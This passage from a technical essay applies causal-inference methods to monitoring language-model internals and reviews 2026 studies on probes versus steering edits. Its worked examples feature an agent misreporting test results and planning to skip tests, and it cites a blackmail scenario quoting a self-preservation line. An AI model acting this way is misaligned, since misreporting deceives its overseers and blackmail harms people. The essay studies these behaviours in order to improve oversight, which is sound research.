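Their remedy is to delete the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in a study of product reviews, before computing the adjustment variables. Overlap still holds if the remaining text reveals nothing about the treatment beyond what the true confounders reveal. Deleting everything that predicts the treatment would remove the confounders too, since they also predict it. A signal inside a network has no list of defining words to delete, and Jiang's refitted probes showed how easily information survives when a direction is deleted.

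Adding more variables to be safe can also eliminate strict overlap. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a proof that this happens as the number of variables grows, and in the simulations of *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), redundant text features eliminated it even though the underlying confounders overlapped well.

Adjustment is more believable for decisions that a company makes outside the network. Suppose its software sends conversations to a stricter filter with a probability that depends on the user's country and subscription. The company knows the rule and has recorded both variables, so it can estimate the filter's effect by comparing filtered and unfiltered conversations among users with the same country and subscription.

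### Instrumental variables

If some confounders are unrecorded, an economist may look for an instrument. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, use air fares as an example. Fares are high around holidays because demand is high, so a simple regression would suggest that dearer tickets sell better. The cost of fuel also moves fares, but for reasons unrelated to demand. It can serve as an instrument if it meets three conditions:

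- It changes the fare (relevance).
- It affects sales only through the fare (exclusion).
- It shares no hidden cause with sales.

For an instrument z with two values, a suspected cause h and an outcome y, the estimate is a ratio:

effect per unit of h = [E(y | z = 1) − E(y | z = 0)] / [E(h | z = 1) − E(h | z = 0)]

If fares are 20 dollars higher in months with expensive fuel and a route sells 100 fewer seats, each extra dollar reduces sales by five seats, the ratio of 100 to 20. To account for other variables, economists use two-stage least squares, which first predicts the fare from fuel costs and the other variables, then regresses sales on the predicted fare and those same variables. The method assumes straight-line relationships and the same price sensitivity for every customer. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) showed that when effects differ, the ratio is the average effect among the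 cases whose treatment the instrument changes, provided the instrument never pushes any case in the opposite direction.

Good instruments are scarce inside a network. A property of the prompt, such as its language or length, changes many activations at once, so it fails the exclusion condition. The forward pass is deterministic, so it adds no variation of its own.

Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, train a model to construct instruments from recorded variables when nobody has supplied one, and they advise caution with the results. An instrument learned from activations would be a function of the prompt, like everything else in the log, and nobody could confirm from the log that it affects behaviour through only one direction.

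### A token chosen by chance

The software picks each next token partly by chance. In the causal model of *Heads or Tails* (2025), each pick uses an independent random number, so if two runs have the same text so far, only chance can make their next tokens differ.

Suppose 1,000 runs of a coding agent share the same prefix, meaning all the text up to some point. Sampling then picks token A in 300 runs and token B in 700. This makes the log a randomised experiment, even though nobody edited anything. Later, the agent misreports its test results in 60 of the A runs (20%) and 35 of the B runs (5%). The difference of 15 percentage points estimates the causal effect of picking A rather than B, with a margin of error of about 5 points. No confounder can explain the difference, because chance decided which runs got which token.

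Suppose a monitor reads a direction some tokens later, and the reading averages 0.5 higher after A than after B. With the token as an instrument, the effect of the direction is 0.15/0.5 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points of misreporting per unit. This holds only if the token affects misreporting through that direction alone.

The same log gives an estimate for every other direction that differs between the groups. A direction that differs by 1.5 would have an estimated effect of 0.10 per unit. Each estimate attributes all 15 points to its own direction, so two such estimates can't both be right unless one direction acts through the other.

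Attention makes it doubtful that a token acts through only one channel, because every later position can read the token directly. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the length of a model's reasoning. They took the first 200 tokens of reasoning on school maths problems and replaced only the first one. After openings that began with "Okay" or "Alright", the smallest of their three models wrote another 1,461 tokens on average. It wrote 419 when "To" replaced that first word and the other 199 tokens stayed the same.

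Liu and colleagues then blocked attention to the first token at the positions where it changed the model's predictions most. This reduced the difference in length between reasoning that opened with "First" and reasoning that opened with "Okay" by 51 to 96%, depending on the model, problem set and cut-off. The token's influence therefore entered at many separate positions, and some of it remained after blocking, so a token's effect need not pass through any one later state. However, all three models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and on programming tasks the same kind of replacement shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5 to 13%.

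An operator can sometimes test the single-channel assumption with a third token. Suppose token C leads to misreporting in 11% of runs and raises the direction by 0.1 compared with B. The estimate from C is then 0.06/0.1 = 0.60 per unit, twice the estimate from A. If each unit has the same effect and the gap is larger than sampling error, one direction can't account for both estimates. Matching estimates would be weaker evidence, because two channels might happen to move in proportion.

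In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used the same randomness to study whole sentences. They used a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, then regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that laid out a plan affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had almost no effect.

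That result comes from a measure that keeps only the regenerated runs in which the sentence's content never returned. What the model writes later partly determines which runs are kept, so the groups are no longer purely random. For example, a model already moving away from blackmail might also be less likely to repeat the sentence. The simpler measure compares runs only by the sentence drawn at that point. It avoids this problem, but it found similar importance for every type of sentence.

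Two conversations in ordinary traffic rarely share a long prefix, but an operator who logs next-token probabilities can still pool runs with different prefixes by weighting each run by the inverse of the probability of the token it drew. This works for tokens that had a reasonable chance of being picked. If the software always takes the most likely token, the choice isn't random and provides no natural experiment.

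### Thresholds

Many moderation systems act when a classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. Cases just above and just below it are nearly alike, but the system treats them differently. A regression discontinuity design compares the two sides:

effect at the threshold = (jump in the average outcome) / (jump in the share of cases treated)

Suppose the share of deleted comments rises from 10% to 80% at the threshold, and the average number of later violations falls from 0.30 to 0.16. The effect of a deletion is then −0.14/0.70 = −0.20 violations. The division is necessary because other rules, such as user reports, also lead to deletions.

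*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Among users with no recent violations, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, from an average of 0.23 for users just below the deletion threshold. Hiding a comment, which Facebook did at a lower threshold, had no detectable effect.

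The design assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly across the threshold. This is plausible for an activation monitor that blocks an answer when its score exceeds 0.9, since neither users nor the model can usually control the score that finely. The assumption would fail if a second safeguard used the same threshold, or if users kept rewording a request until it scored 0.89. The operator also has to know the outcome on both sides of the threshold, which is a problem if reviewers look only at flagged conversations.

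The estimate applies to cases near the threshold and depends on how cases just below it are treated. Comments just below Facebook's deletion threshold were usually hidden, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing. For a monitor, the design measures the effect of blocking an answer or warning a user. It does not show what produced the score or whether the direction behind it drives the model's behaviour.

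Some language models have thresholds inside them, however. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores several sub-networks for each token and uses only the highest-scoring ones. When two sub-networks nearly tie, a tiny difference in the activation decides which one runs. An operator who logs router scores could compare outcomes on either side of these near-ties to estimate the effect of using one sub-network instead of the other. One token's routing probably has little effect on a whole answer, so the estimate would require a great many records.

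### Before and after a model update

A difference-in-differences design compares the change in a treated group with the change in a control group over the same period:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose a company moves its coding assistant to a new model version and keeps its customer-service assistant on the old one. Graders find misreporting in 4% of coding sessions before the update and 7% after it. In customer service, the rate rises from 5% to 6%. The estimated effect of the update is (7 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 2 percentage points.

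The design allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the update. The company can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it could still be wrong for the period after the update. If the company updated the coding assistant because misreporting had just spiked, the rate might have fallen back anyway, and the estimate would wrongly count that decline as an effect of the update. Customers who use the same coding assistant but receive the update a month later would be a better control group, especially if the date depended on something arbitrary, such as their region.

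A monitor can use this design to judge an update as a whole, but not to attribute the change to one internal direction, because an update usually changes much of the network at once. A direction fitted on the old version may also mean something different in the new one, so a jump in the probe's score could come from a change in what the probe measures. The operator should instead compare the model's behaviour before and after the update, with graders judging both in the same way.

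### Following an effect through the text

Pearl's front-door method deals with a hidden common cause of h and y by using a mediator, a variable m that lies between them:

p(y | do(h)) = Σₘ p(m | h) · Σₕ′ p(y | m, h′) · p(h′)

The first factor measures how h changes the mediator. The inner sum holds h at each observed value h′, measures how the mediator changes the outcome, and averages the results.

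Suppose that an early signal is high in half of an agent's runs. The agent writes a plan to skip its tests in 80% of the high runs and 20% of the low runs, and misreports the results at these rates:

| | Plan written | No plan written |
|---|---|---|
| Signal high | 50% | 30% |
| Signal low | 30% | 10% |

The agent misreports in 46% of runs where the signal is high and 14% of runs where it is low, a gap of 32 percentage points. A high signal makes the agent 60 points more likely to write the plan, and writing the plan raises the misreporting rate by 20 points at either signal level. The signal's causal effect is therefore 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and a hidden common cause accounts for the other 20 points of the gap.

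The calculation requires that the signal affect the misreporting only through the plan. The signal and the plan must also have no hidden common cause, and any hidden common cause of the plan and the misreporting must affect the plan only through the signal.

A language model's text fully mediates the effect of the final layer's output on the rest of the run. No later position attends to that output, so it can affect what follows only by changing which token comes next. But applying the method there amounts to repeating the token experiment. The text doesn't carry all the effect of a middle-layer activation, because attention can also pass information from that activation to later positions.

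Even when much of an effect passes through the text, a monitor may not recognise the part that matters. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint and copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. No single sentence stood out, and across the traces, reasoning produced with the hint contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. An operator who recorded only whether the model had mentioned the hint would have missed its influence through the reasoning text.

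### Using a known mechanism

*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result, obtained by adding knowledge about one part of the system. Emulators are neural networks that imitate slow scientific simulations. In historical climate data, carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperature rise together, so an emulator can predict the past well while attributing warming to the wrong one. When researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level in one emulator and let the oceans warm as they actually did, much of the warming near the surface disappeared.

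Physics specifies how a change in carbon dioxide first affects the atmosphere, though not everything that follows. The method, ReRoute, puts this knowledge into the prediction:

prediction = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

Here G is the emulator, x is the current state of the atmosphere, s is the carbon dioxide level and z is the other inputs. Γ is the known first effect of moving from a fixed reference level s₀ to s. The emulator always receives s₀, so it can no longer use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for the oceans. Yao and colleagues then trained it further on the original data, without new experiments.

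They proved that observations and Γ together identify the response under stated assumptions, and a computer checked the core of the proof. In tests against physics-based simulations, ReRoute reduced the error by 18% after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and by 32% when carbon dioxide varied independently of the oceans. It did not reduce the error when carbon dioxide stayed constant while the oceans followed their historical course.

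The proof's assumptions fit activations poorly:

- The researcher must know how the targeted variable enters the system. For an activation, that requires the weights, and someone with the weights can run the edit directly.
- The first effect must be the same in every state. The next block of a language model transforms its input in a curved way, so the effect of a direction varies from prompt to prompt.
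- The targeted variable must be independent of the hidden causes of everything downstream. With partial logs, the prompt is such a cause, and it also determines the activation.
- The observed responses must be enough to fix the response at the new value. For an edit outside the support, this is an assumption that no log can check.

A known mechanism can still help at the point where the software samples a token. Temperature sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities by a known formula. Halving it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the operator halved the temperature for only the token in the example, its probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 would become about 0.155 and 0.845. Misreporting would then fall from 9.5% to 0.155 × 20% + 0.845 × 5%, or about 7.3%. The operator can calculate this from the log because it already contains runs with both tokens. For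 a change that affects hundreds of tokens, the weights on the logged runs become so uneven that a few runs dominate the estimate.

### Sensitivity analysis

A conclusion may still hold when an assumption behind it is only approximately true. A sensitivity analysis calculates how the conclusion changes as the assumption gets further from the truth.

In the token example, let d be the part of the 15-point effect that bypasses the monitored direction. The instrumental estimate of the direction's effect is then (0.15 − d)/0.5. It falls from 0.30 to 0.20 per unit if 5 points bypass the direction, and to zero if all 15 do. If the other route lowers misreporting by 5 points, the estimate rises to 0.40. An overseer who can argue that d lies between −5 and 10 points can conclude that the direction increases misreporting by 10 to 40 points per unit, before allowing for sampling error.

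A similar calculation works for a hidden confounder. In a simple model, the bias is the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the groups. Suppose misreporting is 20 percentage points more common in runs where a probe's score is high. A hidden cause that raises the misreporting rate by 30 points and is 50 points more common in high-score runs would account for 0.5 × 30 = 15 of those 20 points. It would have to raise the rate by 40 points to explain the whole gap.

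In the weapon example, the confounder is present in all of the high-score runs and none of the others, so its own effect could explain anywhere from none of the 85-point gap to all of it. Sensitivity analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed size of that effect, but the plausible range has to come from other evidence, such as a test on an offline copy with the other route blocked.

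### An audit of unstated assumptions

Economists still disagree about whether particular instruments are valid, but papers normally state their assumptions, so it is clear what the disagreement is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether research on model internals also states its assumptions.

They first chose ten papers from several lines of work, including circuits, sparse autoencoders and probes, and one person coded them. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five presented a performance measure, such as the size of the change after an edit, as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. Stating the assumptions matters because edits can mislead too. In one of the ten papers, Makelov and colleagues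 found that activating a direction at right angles to the supposedly relevant one changed the behaviour in the same way.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 relied on a performance measure instead of stated assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

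The larger audit is weaker than its size suggests because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the result of zero in 30 adds little to the ten papers that someone read more fully. Those ten were hand-picked, so they show only that the omission occurs in prominent work. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither sample measures how common the omission is, and they rest their case on the logic of causal claims.

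They propose that a paper should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, vary it in a sensitivity analysis, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

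The instrumental estimate in the token example relies on random sampling from a shared prefix. Its doubtful assumption is that the token acts through only one direction. A third token can test this assumption, and if 5 points of the effect don't go through that direction, the estimate drops to 0.20. An operator could include these facts with the estimate in a monitoring report.

Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to look for real tests. Some papers already do part of this. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) describes its selection of internal features from ordinary reasoning traces as observational, and limits its causal claims to interventions within one trained model. It calls a set of features "sufficient" if activating them improves the model's reasoning in the target language, and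 notes that this does not imply strict logical sufficiency.

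## Experiments that read and changed the same internal signal

A researcher who has a model's weights can test whether an internal signal drives a behaviour instead of guessing from logs. They can measure how well the signal predicts the behaviour, then change the signal and see how the behaviour responds. Several studies from 2026 did both. In most of them, how well a signal predicted the behaviour was a poor guide to the effect of changing it. The reasons differ, and in some cases the problem may be the edit rather than the signal.

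### Forecasts compared with real edits

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took four open models, each with a published SAE for one layer, and eleven tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to pick the latents that an observational importance test linked to each task. They then set each chosen latent to zero on other prompts and recorded the change in the answer's log-probability. They compared this change with two predictions, one from a linear probe on the latent's direction at the last token and one from the model's gradient.

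| Model | Task-latent pairs | Gradient forecast had the right sign | Probe forecast had the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 97% | 35% |

The percentages cover only ablations that had some effect. The probe did worse than a coin flip partly because a forecast of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe forecast almost no change for about a third of the pairs, although the gradient showed an effect. Almost all of those latents were active only at earlier tokens, which the probe didn't read. Such cases were rare in Llama (4%), but the probe still got the sign right only about a third of the time, though on just 23 pairs.

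The probe's estimates of effect size were even further off. For the latents with the largest probe coefficients, Guo and colleagues raised and lowered the activation by a quarter of a standard deviation. The typical response was between 130 and 400 times smaller than the coefficient implied, depending on the model. The gradient matched the response almost exactly, but changes this small are a weak test of the gradient, and the ablations are a stronger one.

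The choice of forecast also affects which latent an overseer would pick. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers identified the candidate latent with the largest steering effect at its maximum observed activation. The gradient ranked that latent first in 16 combinations, and the probe coefficient ranked it first in one.

### Signals that accompany the cause

A probe can predict a property well while relying partly on numbers that carry no information about it. Suppose h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and n is unrelated noise. The difference h₁ − h₂ equals s, so a probe with weights (1, −1) predicts sentiment perfectly. It uses h₂, which alone contains no information about sentiment, only to cancel the noise in h₁. On average, positive and negative reviews differ along (1, 0). If later layers use only h₁, a change along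 (1, −1) has about 71% of the effect of an equally long change along (1, 0), and it also alters h₂.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions with the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ is the covariance of activations within a class, and I is the identity matrix. As λ increases, the direction shifts from one that cancels noise toward that of Δμ. In the two-number example, with noise of variance 1, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

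The researchers used every direction both as a probe and for steering, with steering strengths set so that each edit disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In all three models, the best steering direction for truthfulness and sentiment was closer to Δμ than the best probe direction was. This separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering did change behaviour, so the directions that predict a concept and those that control it were related, but a monitor's own weights were not the best direction for steering.

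The data can also contain a misleading signal that accompanies the one being studied. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. A probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, yet the model flagged only 45.1% of the hazards in its written replies.

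AUROC and detection rate are different measures, so subtracting one from the other makes the comparison look more precise than it is. But the probe made 15 errors in 400 cases (96.25% accuracy), so it missed at most 15 hazards and caught at least 90% of them, more than the model's replies did. Part of this gap came from the scoring software, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised the model's detection rate to 72.9%.

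It is less clear what the probe learned. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, including 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that recognised only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%. Basu and colleagues do not report the probe's results for each half separately, so some of the 98.2% may reflect differences in writing style. The probe also reached 96% at the lowest layer, where activations are still close to the wording of the text.

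### Information that a model holds but does not use

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared reading and steering over the course of training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published copies saved at many points during training. Xun took copies of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training stages and tested each copy on four types of controlled question.

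At step 1,000, the earliest stage tested, a probe could read the target label from the activations of models of every size with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the models couldn't yet answer the questions. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.52 early in training and reached 0.91 only at the end. The label was probably so easy to read because it followed from the wording of the prompts.

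Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved, using random directions of the same length as a control. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random directions' effects. In four of the five exceptions, pushing towards the right answer lowered the model's preference for it, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was a positive effect in the largest model at step 8,000, which was gone by step 16,000. Chance would produce about two exceptions in 48, so the early negative effects are suggestive, but the single positive one means little.

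These results don't settle whether the direction affects the larger models' answers. The largest effect on the answer score was 0.016, while a typical random edit moved the score by 0.029 in the second-largest model and 0.033 in the largest. That noise would have hidden a small real effect. Stronger edits also produced a flat response, which counts against this explanation. But Xun steered only along the probe's weights, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the difference between class averages might have worked better.

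Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, an upper and a lower one, without writing out any steps. Probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, and with 96% accuracy whether the network's solution to a maze contained a valid path.

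Deleting the probes' directions affected performance about as much as deleting random directions, so the network didn't depend on the particular directions the probes had found. The states did matter, since zeroing the upper state throughout cut Sudoku cell accuracy by 19 percentage points. The network may still have used the information about broken rules, because deleting one direction can leave the same information readable in others, as in Jiang's experiments.

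In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined language models that reason in internal states, called latent thoughts, instead of text. They studied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, mainly in GPT-2 small. A Coconut model feeds its last activation back in as its next input. Earlier researchers had seen what looked like a search when a Coconut model solved puzzles about routes through a graph. The first latent thoughts spread probability over several possible next points, and later ones concentrated it on the points that led to the goal.

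Aswal and colleagues trained a comparison model in the same stages but put learned tokens in the thought positions, with no activation fed back. It showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that the feedback carries out a search. They then removed the thoughts from each model at test time:

| Model | Graph puzzles, with → without thoughts | Arithmetic, with → without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
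| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut with partly mixed training stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Standard Coconut did equally well on graph puzzles without the thoughts that looked like a search, but it lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic without its thoughts. One variant of Coconut did better at arithmetic without them.

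A thought that a model doesn't need can still influence its answer. Aswal and colleagues used gradients to find the directions within each thought that most affected the model's error. On graph puzzles, strongly amplifying these directions changed the answers of Coconut and the comparison model more often than amplifying random ones, even though deleting them had preserved accuracy. The labels "used" and "unused" are therefore too coarse, because an edit's effect depends on its size and the task.

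### Redundant components

Removing a useful component may make little difference if other components do the same work. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) looked for this redundancy in mixture-of-experts models, where a router chooses between sub-networks called experts. Engineers shrink such models by removing experts that rank low on some observed statistic, such as how often the router picks them.

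The audit covered 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model: four statistics at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). For each combination, the researchers tested 200 token positions. At each position, they switched off the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic were a good guide to an expert's importance, switching off the highest-ranked expert would worsen the prediction more.

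None of the 60 combinations met the researchers' standard, which required two statistical tests to agree, after correction for the number of tests. As a control, the researchers ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for that token. This ranking predicted the damage at OLMoE's last layer, with an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations, but it did not predict the damage at any of the other 14 layers tested.

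Engmann and colleagues argue that the control shows the sample was large enough. But the strongest of the 60 results had almost the same 95% interval (0.08 to 0.36) as the control (0.09 to 0.37). They rejected that result because the second test didn't confirm it. The audit is good evidence against a strong and consistent relationship, but weak relationships may exist at some layers.

Redundancy explains much of the result. When a model can lose almost any of its experts with little harm, no statistic can usefully rank them by the harm their removal would do. At the early and middle layers tested in OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 8%. At the last layer, the same removal raised the error by 0.43 nats, equivalent to a drop of about 35%.

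Rodrigues and Kang found something similar among SAE latents. Removing the 50 latents with the highest activations lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of the network trained with a different way of computing gradients, both removals lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. The latents in that version were clearly important as a group, but ranking them by activation, which a passive monitor could also do, did not identify the ones that mattered most.

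### Edits that are too weak or in the wrong place

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried many edits on one kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu calls an error overthinking when the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question it got right at least six times out of ten. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, so the signal was real but weak.

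Liu then tested 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on up to 1,273 new questions, varying the directions, strengths and layers. None reliably improved accuracy. The version that targeted each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The edits were strong enough to affect the model. In three versions that Liu examined more closely, they changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but more of the changes did harm than good. The same code also changed how often the model refused requests, which ruled out a simple software fault.

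The direction itself seems to have been the problem. About 88% of it overlapped with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, and uniform steering along that shared direction cut accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the overthinking direction cut accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu thinks the model's ordinary reasoning uses the same direction, so a fixed push disturbs that reasoning. The direction could also be necessary for correct reasoning, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

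A small trained network that adjusted the edit to each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that the 29 fixed edits failed partly because none of them was the right edit. Liu also tested nine versions of fixed steering on Qwen2.5-7B and found no improvement.

In the triage study, the probe and the main steering test used different directions. The steering direction ran from the average activation for hazards that the model missed to the average for those it caught, and it had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the difference between hazardous and harmless cases. Basu and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on strength:

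| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Caught hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

At strength 1, the chosen direction was no better than a random one. At strength 10 it helped, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they tested a random direction at that strength. The counts include only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the stronger edit also made the model raise more false alarms.

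Basu and colleagues also trained an SAE and found 3,695 latents associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to their average level in correctly flagged cases, or to twice that level, changed none of the triage outcomes. They suggest that later layers compensated. But editing random latents had no effect either, so the test can't distinguish a signal the model doesn't use from an edit too weak to change anything. About 9% of the SAE's latents were active at each token, which is not very sparse.

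A test can also fail because the behaviour is already at the limit of its range. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly from activations, but a model trained with rewards never answered truthfully in trials with a rival. Steering by small amounts left the rate of truthful answers at zero in 1,000 trials per condition, but the experiment could have detected only an increase because the rate started at zero.

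### When the edit is the faulty instrument

An edit puts the network into a state that its ordinary inputs may never produce, so when a probe and an edit give conflicting results, the edit could be at fault. There is good evidence that edits can create effects the signal doesn't normally have and hide effects that it does.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an edit can create a false effect. Suppose h₁ tracks a concept but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read h₂, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The activations are (1, 0) in one run and (−1, 0) in another. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the second run into the first:

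(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The output changes because h₂ is now −1, which activates a dormant pathway. Since h₁ has no influence on the output and h₂ was the same in both runs, the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model uses the concept along the diagonal direction. Copying h₁ and h₂ separately would reveal the mistake, since neither copy changes the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that this kind of experiment needs additional evidence, but they don't reject it.

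An ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* reports that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another had a larger effect and made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* reports that when researchers ablated single attention heads in several models, many later layers compensated, but the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

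Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't switch on in response to damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the units, the contribution followed a straight line:

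E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main neuron's signal. It is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the neuron has the same value for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 when the two values are swapped. "Own" is the unit's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is the slope.

Suppose a unit has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the unedited model it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the right verdict. With the main neuron's signal removed, it contributes 1. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like a repair. Of the 68 units, 52 opposed the main neuron in this way. The researchers had chosen units whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth, so this share may not hold for other units.

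On the same scale, standard ablations can be stronger than they seem. Suppose the main neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 3, so λ = activation − 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3, which reverses the signal and triples its strength instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only between −1 and 1 and levelled off below −1. Zeroing an SAE latent is milder in this respect, because most latents are already at zero on most tokens.

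Large edits can also push activations outside the support, the set of values that occur without intervention, as most of Guo and colleagues' steering edits did in their groups of at most eleven prompts. The gradient usually predicted the effect's direction correctly up to a latent's maximum observed activation, but at five times that size, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half. In Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic tests, amplifying random directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the selected directions, so at those strengths the experiment measured general disruption.

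Two reasonable edits can give opposite results about which part of a network matters more. In the maze experiments of Rodrigues and Kang, zeroing the upper state throughout reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the lower state. The order reversed when they replaced a state with the corresponding state from another maze. From step 4 onward, replacing the lower state reduced the share by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the upper state had little effect until the final step. The results can differ because zeroing tests whether the network can do without a state, while replacement tests whether the state carries the details of the current maze. Probes read the path well from both states, so their accuracy didn't show which state the network needed or which one carried those details.

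Outcome measurements can also mislead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models (2026)* measured the effects of steering with both a numerical readout and a judge's assessment. At one setting for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the numerical readout turned negative while the judge's score reached its maximum. Researchers would have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

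These problems most weaken Xun's null results in the largest models and the triage study's SAE test, because neither experiment showed that its edit was strong enough to reveal an effect. Liu's null results are firmer, since the edits changed many answers and the procedure worked for refusal. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is also fairly robust, because it includes gradients at unedited activations and ablations of single latents, and the probe did badly against both.

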